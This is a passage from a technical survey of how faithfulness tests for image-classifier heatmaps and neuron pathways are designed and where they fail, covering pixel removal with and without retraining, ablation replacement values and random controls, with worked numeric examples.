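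Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model they evaluate is not the original one, and that accuracy may stay high because the remaining pixels repeat the erased information. But they argue that if accuracy falls, the erased pixels were very likely informative to the original model. This is plausible for a classifier that uses most of the available evidence. It is less plausible for one that has learned a shortcut, and people often want a classifier explained because it may have done so.

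### What the shape of the erased area reveals

Retraining creates another problem because the new network can learn from where pixels were removed. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that must tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and ROAR replaces the marked pixels with a flat patch. The new network can infer the answer from the patch's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

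One experiment tested how much the shapes of the erased areas reveal by training networks on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which show where pixels were erased but not what any pixel looked like. The best network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on full pictures.

Their remedy is to make the erased area hard to recognise by replacing each erased pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one has a weight of 1/12. If the direct neighbours have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new value before noise is 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves for all the missing values together.

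With this replacement, retraining changed the ranking of eight heatmap methods very little. The rank correlation between results with and without retraining was 0.84 when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first. With a fixed colour, these correlations were only 0.15 and 0.09. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and called the resulting test remove and debias, or ROAD. It took 33 seconds for one heatmap method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

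The two removal orders also agreed more closely. The rank correlation between them was 0.01 with a fixed colour and no retraining, and 0.58 with the new replacement. Perfect agreement would be unrealistic, since one order tests sufficiency and the other necessity.

Besides being faster, ROAD tests the original classifier, so its results can show a shortcut that only this classifier uses. Its weakness is that averaging neighbouring pixels can restore what the test was supposed to remove. When the erased pixels are scattered, most of their values can be recovered from their neighbours, whereas a large erased patch can only be filled with a smooth blend from its edges.

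### Filling the gap with a generative model

A generative model, trained to complete pictures, can fill a large gap with realistic texture. The quantity Chang and colleagues want is the classifier's average output over everything that could plausibly be in the gap:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[\,p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\,\big]$$

Here r is the erased region, x_r is its content, x_∖r is the rest of the picture, and c is the class. The true distribution of plausible contents is unknown, so samples from the generative model stand in for it.

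They used this replacement both to create heatmaps and to test them. To create a heatmap, their program searches for a small region that keeps the log-odds of the class high when the fill-in model replaces everything else. To test a heatmap, they removed pixels from 1,533 correctly classified ImageNet pictures in the heatmap's order of importance, filled the gaps with the same model, and counted how many pixels they had to remove to lower the log-odds by a given percentage. They had to remove the fewest pixels with heatmaps created using that fill-in model.

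That comparison favours their own method, as they acknowledge, because they used the same model in making the maps and in judging them. But maps made with two other fillers, a simpler generative model and an average of nearby pixels, also beat maps made with blurred or random references.

With a realistic filling, the test measures only the evidence that the rest of the picture does not already imply. If a tester erases a goose's head and the generative model draws a new one from the visible body, the classifier still outputs "goose" and the head seems unimportant. A map that highlights the head can therefore score badly even if the classifier relied on it. The filling can also be wrong, or add an object that was not there, so it is worth checking a sample of the completed pictures before trusting the scores.

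### Changing every pixel by one unit

Nieradzik and colleagues avoid removing anything. They change every colour value in the picture by just 1 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The direction of each change comes from the gradient of the loss L, which measures how badly the classifier predicts the class:

$$x^* = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right), \qquad \epsilon = \frac{1}{255}$$

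The formula uses values scaled from 0 to 1, so ε is one unit. People can't see the changes, but each one increases the loss, so the probability of the class often drops sharply. This is a well-known form of adversarial attack. The test then undoes the changes in the order given by the heatmap. If the heatmap is good, the probability recovers quickly.

The resulting curves are much smoother. The probability rose or stayed the same in 96.7% of steps, compared with 67.1% for insertion on black. The test also ranked the random map last of 16 maps and a map of edges second to last in all 15 combinations of network and dataset. Insertion on a blurred picture gave each of these two maps the expected rank in 12 combinations. Deletion ranked the random map last in two combinations and the edge map second to last in three.

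SmoothGrad came first with an average of 0.562 and the input gradient second with 0.544. This ranking is partly built into the test. For changes this small, the rise in the loss is roughly the sum of each pixel's contribution:

$$L(x^*) - L(x) \approx \epsilon\sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Undoing the change at pixel i removes about ε|∂L/∂x_i| from this sum, so recovery is fastest when the pixels with the largest absolute gradients are restored first. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this order is the same whether the gradient is of the loss or of the class probability. The test's design therefore makes a map of absolute gradients close to the best possible answer, whether or not it is a good explanation. With blurred insertion, by contrast, the input gradient scored 0.638, well below Grad-CAM's 0.786.

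The requirement that edges come second to last is also debatable, because it assumes that all 14 real methods are better than an edge detector, and several of them were not under ROAR. Although each change is tiny, the program computes the pattern of changes to mislead the network, so calling the pictures "in-distribution" is questionable.

The test reliably shows only whether a map marks the pixels to which the prediction is most sensitive for the image as it stands. It cannot show which pixels would change the prediction if they were removed. The attack fails where the output is flat, as in the one-input example in the first section, and the researchers skip pictures on which it fails.

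### Fine-tuning once and removing less

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) combine light retraining with smaller removals. They fine-tune a copy of the classifier on pictures with up to a fraction β of their pixels erased at random. Because the erased areas do not come from any heatmap, the copy cannot learn to infer a class from their shape, and the same copy can be used to test every heatmap method.

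The test removes a random part of the highest-ranked pixels, never more than the copy has seen removed in training. For example, suppose a picture has 1,000 pixels and β is 10%, so the limit is 100 pixels. If the explanation contains the top 500 pixels, removing half of it would exceed the limit by 150 pixels, so the test removes a random fifth instead.

To check the test itself, they replaced more and more of each heatmap with noise, which gave six versions in a known order of quality. They then compared this order with the one each test produced by removing the highest-ranked pixels. In the table, −1 means the test ranked the versions correctly and 1 means it ranked them backwards. SG² stands for SmoothGrad-Squared.

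| Test | CIFAR-100, SG² | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SG² | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.69 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | −0.83 | 0.63 |
| Random partial removal | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM versions almost exactly backwards on CIFAR-100. F-Fidelity had the best result in every column, but random partial removal without fine-tuning matched it in three of the four. Much of the improvement over plain removal therefore seems to come from removing fewer pixels at a time. When they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, all four tests, including plain removal, recovered the correct order in every case.

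Ordering noisy versions of one map is easier than ordering maps from different methods, so these results do not show that F-Fidelity can pick the best method. The fine-tuned copy also differs somewhat from the classifier that the map explains. A tester can at least check whether the copy makes the same predictions on clean pictures and whether its heatmaps look the same.

### Smooth maps have an advantage

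The original ROAR experiments already suggested that smoothness matters. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two best-performing methods seemed to erase whole objects, while the others erased pixels scattered across the image. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so erasing scattered pixels leaves most of the information in place, unlike erasing a solid region.

Song and colleagues tested this with rankings that contain no information about any classifier. They erased half of each picture in CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, and retrained. Accuracy was 71.0% when they erased random single pixels and 28.2% when they erased one random rectangle of the same area. Lower accuracy counts as a better result in ROAR, so the rectangle looks like a much better explanation than the single pixels.

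They then blurred ordinary heatmaps with a Gaussian filter or a maximum filter, which replaces each score with the largest score nearby. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the classifier, yet the Gaussian filter improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the maximum filter in 74. For ROAD, the numbers were 78 and 76.

Some of these improvements may be real. Blurring a gradient map adds no information, but like averaging noisy measurements, it can make the existing information easier to use, so a blurred map may rank regions better than a speckled one. This reasoning does not apply to the random rectangles. To separate real improvements from spurious ones, a tester can apply the same blur to every map in the comparison and include equally smooth random maps as a control.

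*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar case. In its ROAR test on CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations did slightly better than the paper's own method. The researchers suspected that smoothness was the reason, and when they smoothed their own maps, they got a similar result to the other two methods.

### Results for pathway gradients

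Khakzar and colleagues tested their pathway-gradient heatmaps with least-relevant-first removal and ROAR. They ran the removal test on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs. ROAR needed 105 retraining runs by their count, so they left ImageNet out of that test. The table gives the area under each curve, which shows how much the output changed for removal and the accuracy of the retrained networks for ROAR. Lower is better in every column.

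| Heatmap | Removal, CIFAR-10 | Removal, Birdsnap | Removal, ImageNet | ROAR, CIFAR-10 | ROAR, Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.037 | 0.090 | 0.046 | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.028 | 0.085 | 0.044 | 0.702 | 0.243 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.041 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Pathway gradient, marginal contribution | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.117 |
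| Pathway gradient, integrated gradients on neurons | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.524 | 0.090 |

Both kinds of pathway gradient did far better than the gradient methods that work directly on pixels. On ImageNet, for example, removing the pixels that integrated gradients on pixels identified as unimportant changed the output about four times as much as removing those identified by integrated gradients on neurons. Compared with Grad-CAM, the pathway gradients did slightly better in some cases and slightly worse in others.

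Smoothing improved the pathway gradient on every test. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the ROAR score by 0.050, five times the gap between the unsmoothed map and Grad-CAM. On Birdsnap it moved the pathway gradient from just behind Grad-CAM to just ahead. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that smoothness helps Grad-CAM on ROAR, and later experiments by Song and colleagues support this. The fact that the smoothed maps ranked first is therefore weak evidence that they are more faithful than Grad-CAM.

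The larger gap, between pathway gradients and maps computed directly on pixels, is more convincing because it appears both with and without retraining. However, the table of scores doesn't include smoothed pixel methods, a random ranking, or an edge filter. Smoothing integrated gradients on pixels in the same way would show how much of the gap remains.

None of these scores tests the pathway, because Khakzar and colleagues removed the pixels from the input of the full network, where every neuron could respond.

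## Removing neurons and channels, or keeping only the pathway

One can test a pathway directly by changing neurons or channels instead of pixels. Keeping only the pathway tests whether it is sufficient for the prediction, and removing only the pathway tests whether it is necessary.

### The two tests

1. Run the clean image through the network and record the predicted class and its logit.
2. Keep the pathway alone. Layer by layer, replace the activation of every unit outside it with a chosen value, such as zero, and let the pathway's own units respond to whatever reaches them.
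3. Remove the pathway instead, and let all the other units respond.
4. Replace every unit, to find the logit that remains when no unit responds to the image.
5. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with random sets of units of the same size.

In step 2, the kept units can take new values, whereas the pathway gradient leaves every activation as it was on the clean image.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) puts the results of both tests on a common scale. For one image, the scores are

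$$K = \frac{m(P)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad R = \frac{m(M\setminus P)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where m(M) is the logit of the full network, m(P) the logit with only the pathway kept, m(M∖P) the logit with the pathway removed, and m(∅) the logit with every unit replaced. An ideal pathway has K = 1 and R = 0. The paper calls K "faithfulness" and R "completeness", but K measures only the output, and R has nothing to do with the completeness of integrated gradients.

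The network with four hidden neurons from the earlier sections has a logit of 6, made up of contributions of 6, 4, −5 and 1 from A, B, C and D. With zero as the replacement value, the scores are:

| Pathway | Logit, kept alone | K | Logit, removed | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 10 | 1.67 | −4 | −0.67 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.17 | 5 | 0.83 |

Neuron A gets a perfect score on both tests, although the pathway omits C, which lowered the logit by 5. In every row R = 1 − K, so the removal test adds no information. This always happens when the output is a plain sum of contributions. The two tests can disagree only if units affect each other, as they do in a deep network.

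### Choosing the replacement value

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists the values that researchers use when they remove parts of language models. The same choices exist for image classifiers:

- Zero ablation sets the unit to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the unit's average over a set of reference inputs.
- Resample ablation uses the unit's value on another input.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that harms the model's performance least.
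- Gaussian noising adds random noise to the input and uses the activations that result.

The paper calls zero an arbitrary value for a language model's components. Zero is easier to defend after a ReLU, but it can still be unusual for a particular channel. Suppose a channel has the value 5 on every image and adds 5 to the dog logit. Zero ablation lowers the logit by 5, while mean and resample ablation leave it unchanged. Zero ablation therefore shows which channels the logit depends on, while the other two show which channels set this image apart from the reference images.

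Mean ablation can also produce values that never occur. If a channel is 0 on nine images out of ten and 10 on the tenth, its mean is 1, which no image produces. Averaging over positions as well gives every position the same value, which erases where the feature was. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists similar objections: mean ablation can put the model in an unfamiliar state, have unpredictable effects, and remove variation that the model depends on. The paper uses mean ablation anyway, partly because a stricter test was much harder to satisfy.

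In resample ablation, each value is realistic on its own, but the combination may not be. If half the channels come from a dog and the other half from a car, the network may be in a state that no photograph could cause, and the car's channels may add evidence for "car". A tester can reduce this problem by taking the replacement from a copy of the same photograph without the object, as Żukowska and colleagues did, or by averaging results over many replacement images.

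### Size-matched random controls

Removing a random set of units of the same size shows how much of the drop in the logit comes simply from removing that much of the network. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports this comparison for language models, with connections as the units. The task was indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence about two people with the name of the one who receives something. Removing the circuit lowered median accuracy to 0.52, while removing the same number of random connections left it at 0.98.

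*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) found that removing a candidate circuit did not always have a significantly larger effect than removing a random circuit of the same size.

One random set is not enough for comparison, because results vary between sets. If the pathway beats 100 random sets, the chance that another random set would do as well as the pathway is about 1 in 101.

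The random sets should match the pathway in size and also come only from active neurons, drawn layer by layer as in the weight test for pathways. If 60% of a network's neurons are silent on an image, a random set of 1,000 neurons contains only about 400 active ones. Setting the other 600 to zero does nothing, so the control makes the pathway look more necessary than it is. If the tester keeps only the chosen neurons instead, the same control makes the pathway look more sufficient than it is. Ranking neurons by activation gives another useful comparison, because it selects active neurons without considering the class.

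A pathway can beat the control without being the only possible one. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) makes this point about a related test, which repeats the whole selection procedure under the null hypothesis that the labels within each pair are interchangeable. Rejecting that hypothesis does not show that the selected set is minimal or unique.

### A sufficient pathway that the network did not use

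A small network shows how a pathway can pass the sufficiency test without having carried the prediction:

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \quad p = \mathrm{ReLU}(u), \quad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(1-u), \quad y = p + q$$

At x = 1, u and p are both 1 and q is 0, so the output y = 1 comes through u and p. Setting u to 0 makes p 0 but raises q to ReLU(1 − 0) = 1. The output y is therefore still 1, but it now comes through q, which was 0 on the clean input.

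This affects the search for a pathway as well as the test. Keeping only q gives an output of 1, whereas keeping only u or only p gives 0. The pruning objective is to find the smallest mask that preserves the output, so pruning selects q, even though q is the one neuron that contributed nothing.

The table gives the output for four candidate pathways. The last two columns give the output when the tester repeats each test while holding q at its clean value of zero.

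| Pathway | Kept alone | Removed | Kept alone, q held at zero | Removed, q held at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u and p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| p and q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The removal test correctly rejects q, but it also rejects u and p, the real pathway, because q takes over when they are removed. The pair p and q passes both ordinary tests, but when the tester keeps only this pair, p is 0 and the whole output comes from q. A pathway can therefore pass both tests without working as it did on the clean input.

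With q held at zero, only u and p pass. A tester can apply this to a real network by repeating both tests with every originally silent neuron held at zero. This does not catch neurons that were weakly active at first and become much more active, so comparing each kept neuron's activation with its clean value also helps. Zhang and McMillan's clean-channel probe applies a related check to heatmaps.

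The replacement value matters here too. The output y is 1 for any u from 0 to 1, so replacing u with 0 or 0.5 does not show that u can affect y. Replacing it with 3, a value from some other input, would raise y to 3.

### Silent neurons in VGG16

Khakzar and colleagues measured how often this happens in VGG16, using 1,000 ImageNet images and pathways that kept 10% of the neurons. They first built a pruning algorithm designed to keep silent neurons. It repeatedly scores the remaining neurons by their estimated effect on the output and removes those with the lowest scores. Silent neurons score zero, so an ordinary version would remove them first. This version skips them, so they can become active as it removes other neurons. About 69% of the neurons it kept had been silent on the clean image.

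The share was about 8% for distillation guided routing when all gates started at 1. Starting the gates at random values between 0 and 1 moved the pathways further from the originally active neurons. This is probably because gates of 1 leave the network unchanged, while random gates alter its activations from the start, and the program then has to recover the prediction from them. The two contribution scores exclude silent neurons by design.

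The 69% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the algorithm never checks whether its pathways preserve the prediction. Lin and colleagues later tested the algorithm on AlexNet and VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG16. Its pathways gave the correct class for only 8.39% of ImageNet images on AlexNet and 3.76% on VGG-11, so a sufficiency test would have rejected most of them. The 8% for distillation guided routing is more worrying in practice, because that method accepts only gates that preserve the top class.

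Neither figure measures how much the silent neurons contributed once they became active. To find out, a tester could hold them at zero and see whether the pathway still preserves the prediction.

Khakzar and colleagues also argue that a silent neuron does not contribute to the clean prediction. This is true if the reference value is zero. But if a neuron detects wheels and lowers the dog logit, its silence helps distinguish a dog picture from a car picture, and mean ablation would give it a role. This role differs from the neuron's effect when it becomes active in a pruned network, so it does not justify including the neuron for its new activity.

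To see what the pathways encoded, the researchers restricted VGG16 to each one and generated a picture that maximised the response. For a photograph of figs and pathways with 2% of the neurons, the contribution-based methods produced pictures of figs. The pictures from the pruning methods looked like noise, except when distillation guided routing started from ones. In a bird example, the top neuron in the last convolutional layer responded to the bird's eye for the contribution-based methods and to feathers for distillation guided routing from ones. For the other pruning methods, the top neuron was unrelated to the picture.

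These pictures agree with the silent-neuron counts but add little evidence, because there are only a few of them and any pathway of strongly active neurons is likely to reproduce something from the image. When the researchers kept all the active neurons, the generated picture resembled the whole original photograph.

Units that stay active can also change their role when other units are removed. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed neurons from the language model GPT-2 and checked the 26 attention heads in its known circuit for the indirect-object task. Removing the 30% of neurons with the smallest weights left all 26 heads intact, but the heads that normally copy the correct name now supported the wrong one. Their contribution went from +3.576 to −1.102, and accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, compared with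 35.6% when a random 30% were removed. A test of a pathway therefore needs to check whether its units' contributions keep the same sign and a similar size, as well as whether the units are still present or active.

### Units with a backup

Necessity tests that remove one unit at a time can miss units that matter when another unit can produce the same output. Suppose y = max(a, b) with a = b = 1. Setting either input to zero leaves y at 1, but setting both to zero gives 0. A tester who removes one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. Max-pooling creates this situation when two positions in the same pooling window share the highest value.

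A ReLU network can compute b + ReLU(a − b). On the clean input, the ReLU neuron outputs zero. If the tester removes b, the neuron becomes active and restores the output. Holding the neuron at zero would make b look necessary and a unnecessary. The result would be reversed in a network that computes a + ReLU(b − a), although both networks give the same output for all non-negative a and b. The opposite results reflect a real difference in the networks' internal structure, but they do not show which input is more important.

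Removing units in groups can uncover backups that single removals miss, but there are many groups to try. VGG16's last convolutional layer has 512 channels, which make 130,816 pairs. In *Circuit Condensation*, removing the whole circuit reduced the model to near-chance accuracy on the indirect-object task, but only 15% of the circuit's connections mattered when removed individually. These circuits came from models given extra training to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections. Without that training, the median share was 0%.

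Researchers have also measured compensation, where one part of a network takes over after another is removed. GPT-2's circuit for the indirect-object task includes backup heads that take over when the usual name-copying heads fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well two rankings could find these backups. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone gave an AUC between 0.603 and 0.753, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by their effect given the removal of other heads gave 0.941 to 0.974. These ranges cover zero, mean, resample and Gaussian replacement, so the advantage did not depend on which of the four was used.

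Faumi and Sumanathilaka studied another GPT-2 circuit, which completes a range of years with a later year. After they removed attention heads, one remaining head had a larger causal effect than before, which they interpret as compensation for the removed heads.

There is clear evidence of redundancy in image classifiers. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, kept only a tenth of the last-stage channels in ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, and trained a new linear classifier on them. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fell from 88.23% to 87.50%. With random channels it was 87.51%, so almost any tenth of the channels was enough. But the new classifier could learn to use whatever channels remained, so this tests the information in those channels rather than the original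 classifier's pathway. The same objection applies to erasing pixels and then retraining.

### Results for GEN-CNP

Lin and colleagues ran both tests on GEN-CNP, the separate network they trained to predict pathways. In the keep-only test, they gave the other methods the same average pathway size. The table shows the results for VGG-11 on ImageNet, where the full network's accuracy was 99.92%. In the removal test, the pathways contained 20% to 80% of the neurons, and the last column gives the lowest and highest accuracy across these sizes.

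| Selection of neurons | Accuracy, kept alone | Fall in confidence (points) | Accuracy, removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.12% | 95.32 | not tested |
| Largest activations | 96.49% | 92.27 | 0.09–81.67% |
| Marginal contribution | 99.90% | 95.31 | 0.49–0.73% |
| Integrated gradients on neurons | 99.90% | 95.29 | 0.53–0.70% |
| Distillation guided routing from ones | 99.95% | 94.20 | 0.10–0.40% |
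| Distillation guided routing from random gates | 99.94% | 94.66 | 88.31–89.34% |
| GEN-CNP | 99.74% | 23.80 | 0.07–0.17% |

The methods differ little in accuracy on the keep-only test. Even ranking by activation, which does not use the class, reached 96.49%. The random control is easy to beat because its accuracy is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

The methods differ much more in confidence. With most of them, the probability of the predicted class fell by about 95 percentage points, so the class stayed on top with a probability of only a few per cent. With GEN-CNP, it fell by 23.80 points. Part of this advantage comes from training, because GEN-CNP learns to reproduce the full network's probabilities and the contribution scores do not. The averages also do not fit the paper's formula, which counts only images that keep their class but divides by the number of all images. Random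 pathways kept the class so rarely that this formula could not give a fall of 95 points, so the average must cover a different set of images.

Pathways from distillation guided routing with random starting gates preserved 99.94% accuracy when kept alone, but accuracy was still 88% to 89% when they were removed. In the small network above, q showed the same pattern, as it was sufficient but had been silent. Silent neurons would explain why removing up to 80% of VGG-11's neurons did so little damage. Khakzar and colleagues had also found that random starting gates lead away from the originally active neurons. Alternatively, backups could produce the same scores, as with max(a, b). Counting the silent neurons in the pathways would help distinguish these explanations.

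Lin and colleagues also take the removal test as evidence that GEN-CNP finds the most important neurons. But four of the methods reduce accuracy to or close to 0.1%, the level of guessing, so the differences between them mean little. The test also has no random control, and removing a random 20% of the active neurons might have reduced the network to guessing too.

Another limitation of the ImageNet results is that Lin and colleagues trained and tested the classifiers on the same images, the ImageNet validation set shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. This is why accuracy is close to 100%, and the pathways may partly reflect memorised pictures. The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence because they come from separate test images. On CIFAR-10, the full VGG-11 was 92.56% accurate. Keeping only the GEN-CNP pathway gave 92.14% accuracy and lowered confidence by 9.04 points. Confidence fell by 24.84 points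 for distillation guided routing from ones and by about 60 for the contribution scores.

A mask can preserve a label without explaining it. Lin and colleagues combined the pathways for images of one class into a class pathway and applied it to other images of that class. On CIFAR-10, the GEN-CNP class pathways raised AlexNet's accuracy from 77.46% to 100%. They suggest that the pathways remove noisy neurons. However, the tester chooses the pathway according to the image's class, so the mask itself can reveal the class. A faithful pathway should reproduce the network's mistakes, but these pathways corrected all of them. A simple check would be to apply the dog pathway to pictures of cats. If the network still outputs "dog", the mask is producing the label.

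### Removing channels in a chosen order

A tester can also rank the channels and remove more and more of them, rather than test one fixed pathway. Shu did this for the last stage of a convolutional classifier. Shu reconstructed a picture from each channel and ranked the channels by how much of the picture's energy lay in the tail of one Birman cat, then used that ranking for every test image of a Birman. The table shows the average probability of "Birman" after setting channels to zero in three orders, with 50 random draws for the control.

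| Channels removed | High-ranked first | Random | Low-ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The ranking contains information about the classifier and also works on images other than the one that produced it. Only the classifier head comes after these channels, so no silent neuron in a later convolutional layer can become active and compensate.

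The same figures also provide a sufficiency test. Removing the lowest-ranked 70% of channels leaves the highest-ranked 30% and gives a probability of 0.88. Keeping a random 30% gives 0.83, so the highest-ranked channels are only slightly better at preserving the class. Removing the highest-ranked 70% lowers the probability much more than random removal does, but it is still 0.61. Evidence for the class is therefore spread over many channels, including low-ranked ones.

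The experiment covers one class and one region, so it is weak evidence that the tail itself matters. High-ranked channels may also have larger activations or classifier weights for reasons unrelated to the tail. Ranking the channels by the cat's face or by a patch of background would show whether the effect is specific to the tail.

### How the ablation method affects the score

Researchers have studied this question in more detail in language models. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested GPT-2's circuit for the indirect-object task. They scored it by the percentage of the logit gap between the correct and incorrect names that remains when only the circuit is kept. The original study had reported a score of 87%, using mean ablation on whole attention heads at specific word positions.

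Replacing connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Using resample ablation instead of mean ablation lowered it, as did replacing activations at every word position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The circuit's definition specifies connections and word positions, but the version of the test that best matched this definition had a median score well over 100%.

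The score also depends on how testers average the results. Suppose the full network's logits on two images are 10 and 1, and the pathway's are 8 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 5/5.5, or 91%. Averaging the two percentages gives (80% + 200%)/2 = 140%. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of discrepancy in real scores, and a wide spread between individual prompts. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while failing on many inputs, which is a serious problem for a pathway that is supposed to explain a single image.

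Miller and colleagues also tested tiny transformers that a program had compiled from known algorithms, so the correct circuit should have been clear. In one of them, a connection carried only information about word positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, but resample ablation leaves it intact, so the connection counts as unnecessary. Three search methods that used or approximated resample ablation matched the resample-ablation circuit perfectly but seemed to make mistakes when compared with the zero-ablation circuit. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task a circuit has to perform. The same choice of ablation arises for the classifier channel that has the value 5 on every image.

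Later results differ on whether the choice of ablation matters. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits did slightly better on the kind of input used to find them than on other kinds. This advantage was significant in every model with resample ablation and in none with mean ablation. With zero ablation it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. *Circuit Condensation* used resample ablation throughout. With mean ablation instead, one circuit kept an accuracy of 0.92, while two others for the same task, in different models, fell to 0.00. By contrast, *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) got the same result with zero, mean and input-specific ablation. In each case, removing a group of heads lowered accuracy on an unusual version of addition to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%.

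With zero ablation, keeping only the selected components and removing them can also rank selection methods differently. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested sets of attention heads this way in a language model with three billion weights. In several languages, the heads chosen by one method gave the highest accuracy when kept alone, but removing them did much less damage than removing the heads chosen by another method. The paper suggests that other heads carry the same information, or that keeping only the selected heads removes some that interfere.

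*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits in language models, partly addresses the problem by standardising the test. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), MIB scores each method over a range of circuit sizes and takes the area under the curve, so the result does not depend on one chosen size. Image pathways would benefit from the same scoring, since there is no agreed share of neurons to keep. A standard ablation makes scores comparable, but the ranking of methods may depend on the replacement value. Repeating the test with zero and with resampled values would show whether the ranking holds.

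## Comparing pathways with and without a channel mask

A researcher can use a channel mask to force a pathway through channels that already seem important, rather than leaving the choice of pathway to a selection rule. The mask keeps chosen channels in each layer and sets the rest to zero. *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network* (Lyu, Pang and Wang, 2024) describes a heatmap method in which the mask is optional, so a tester can run it with and without the mask.

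### Pixel diffusion pathways

In this method, a pathway is everything that spreads from one pixel to one channel, not a selected set of neurons. Lyu and colleagues follow each pixel through VGG16's 13 convolutional and 5 pooling layers.

1. Run the clean image through the classifier. Record which neurons are active after each ReLU and which positions win each max-pooling.
2. Take the colour values of one pixel and ignore all the others.
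3. At each convolutional layer, rotate the filters by 180 degrees, add 1 to every weight, and spread the pixel through them. A 3-by-3 filter turns one pixel into a 3-by-3 patch in every channel.
4. Set the result to zero wherever the neuron was inactive on the clean image. At each pooling layer, keep only the positions that won.
5. If using the channel mask, set every channel to zero that is not important for classification.
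6. Add up the values in each channel. The sum is the intensity of the pathway from that pixel to that channel.
7. Repeat for every pixel. The heatmap shows the intensity of each pixel's largest pathway.

For a convolutional layer l, the steps amount to

$$P^{l}_{o}(u) = K_o\,R_o(u)\sum_{c}\sum_{d} P^{l-1}_{c}(u-d)\,\big(\tilde W_{oc}(d)+1\big), \qquad H = \max_o \sum_u P^{l}_{o}(u)$$

where P(u) is the pathway's value at position u, c is a channel in the previous layer and o a channel in this one. W̃ is the rotated filter, and d runs over its positions. R is 1 where the neuron was active on the clean image and 0 elsewhere, K is the channel mask, and H is the pixel's score in the heatmap.

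Rotating the filter describes the same connections from the pixel's side instead of the neuron's. The weight a neuron applies to the pixel on its left also carries that pixel's value one step to the right, so the filter appears reversed from the pixel's position.

The method needs no search and trains no second network. Lyu and colleagues applied it to VGG16 networks they had trained on CIFAR-10 (83% accuracy) and on the MNIST digits (98% accuracy).

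### Overlap with the important channels

For a few images from each dataset, Lyu and colleagues plotted the ten largest unmasked pathways in each layer next to the ten most important channels. The pathways covered nearly all of the important channels in every layer. The paper gives no count, but the overlap is well above chance, since two random sets of ten would share 1.6 channels on average in a layer of 64 and 0.2 in a layer of 512.

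The paper never defines "important", so it is less clear what the pathways overlap with. It refers to the "largest feature maps for classification" and plots their normalised intensity, which suggests that it ranks channels by activation. However, a strongly active channel may have little effect on the classification. *CHIP* (2019) uses a definition closer to the usual meaning. It switches off some of a layer's channels at a time and learns each channel's importance for a class from the change in the prediction.

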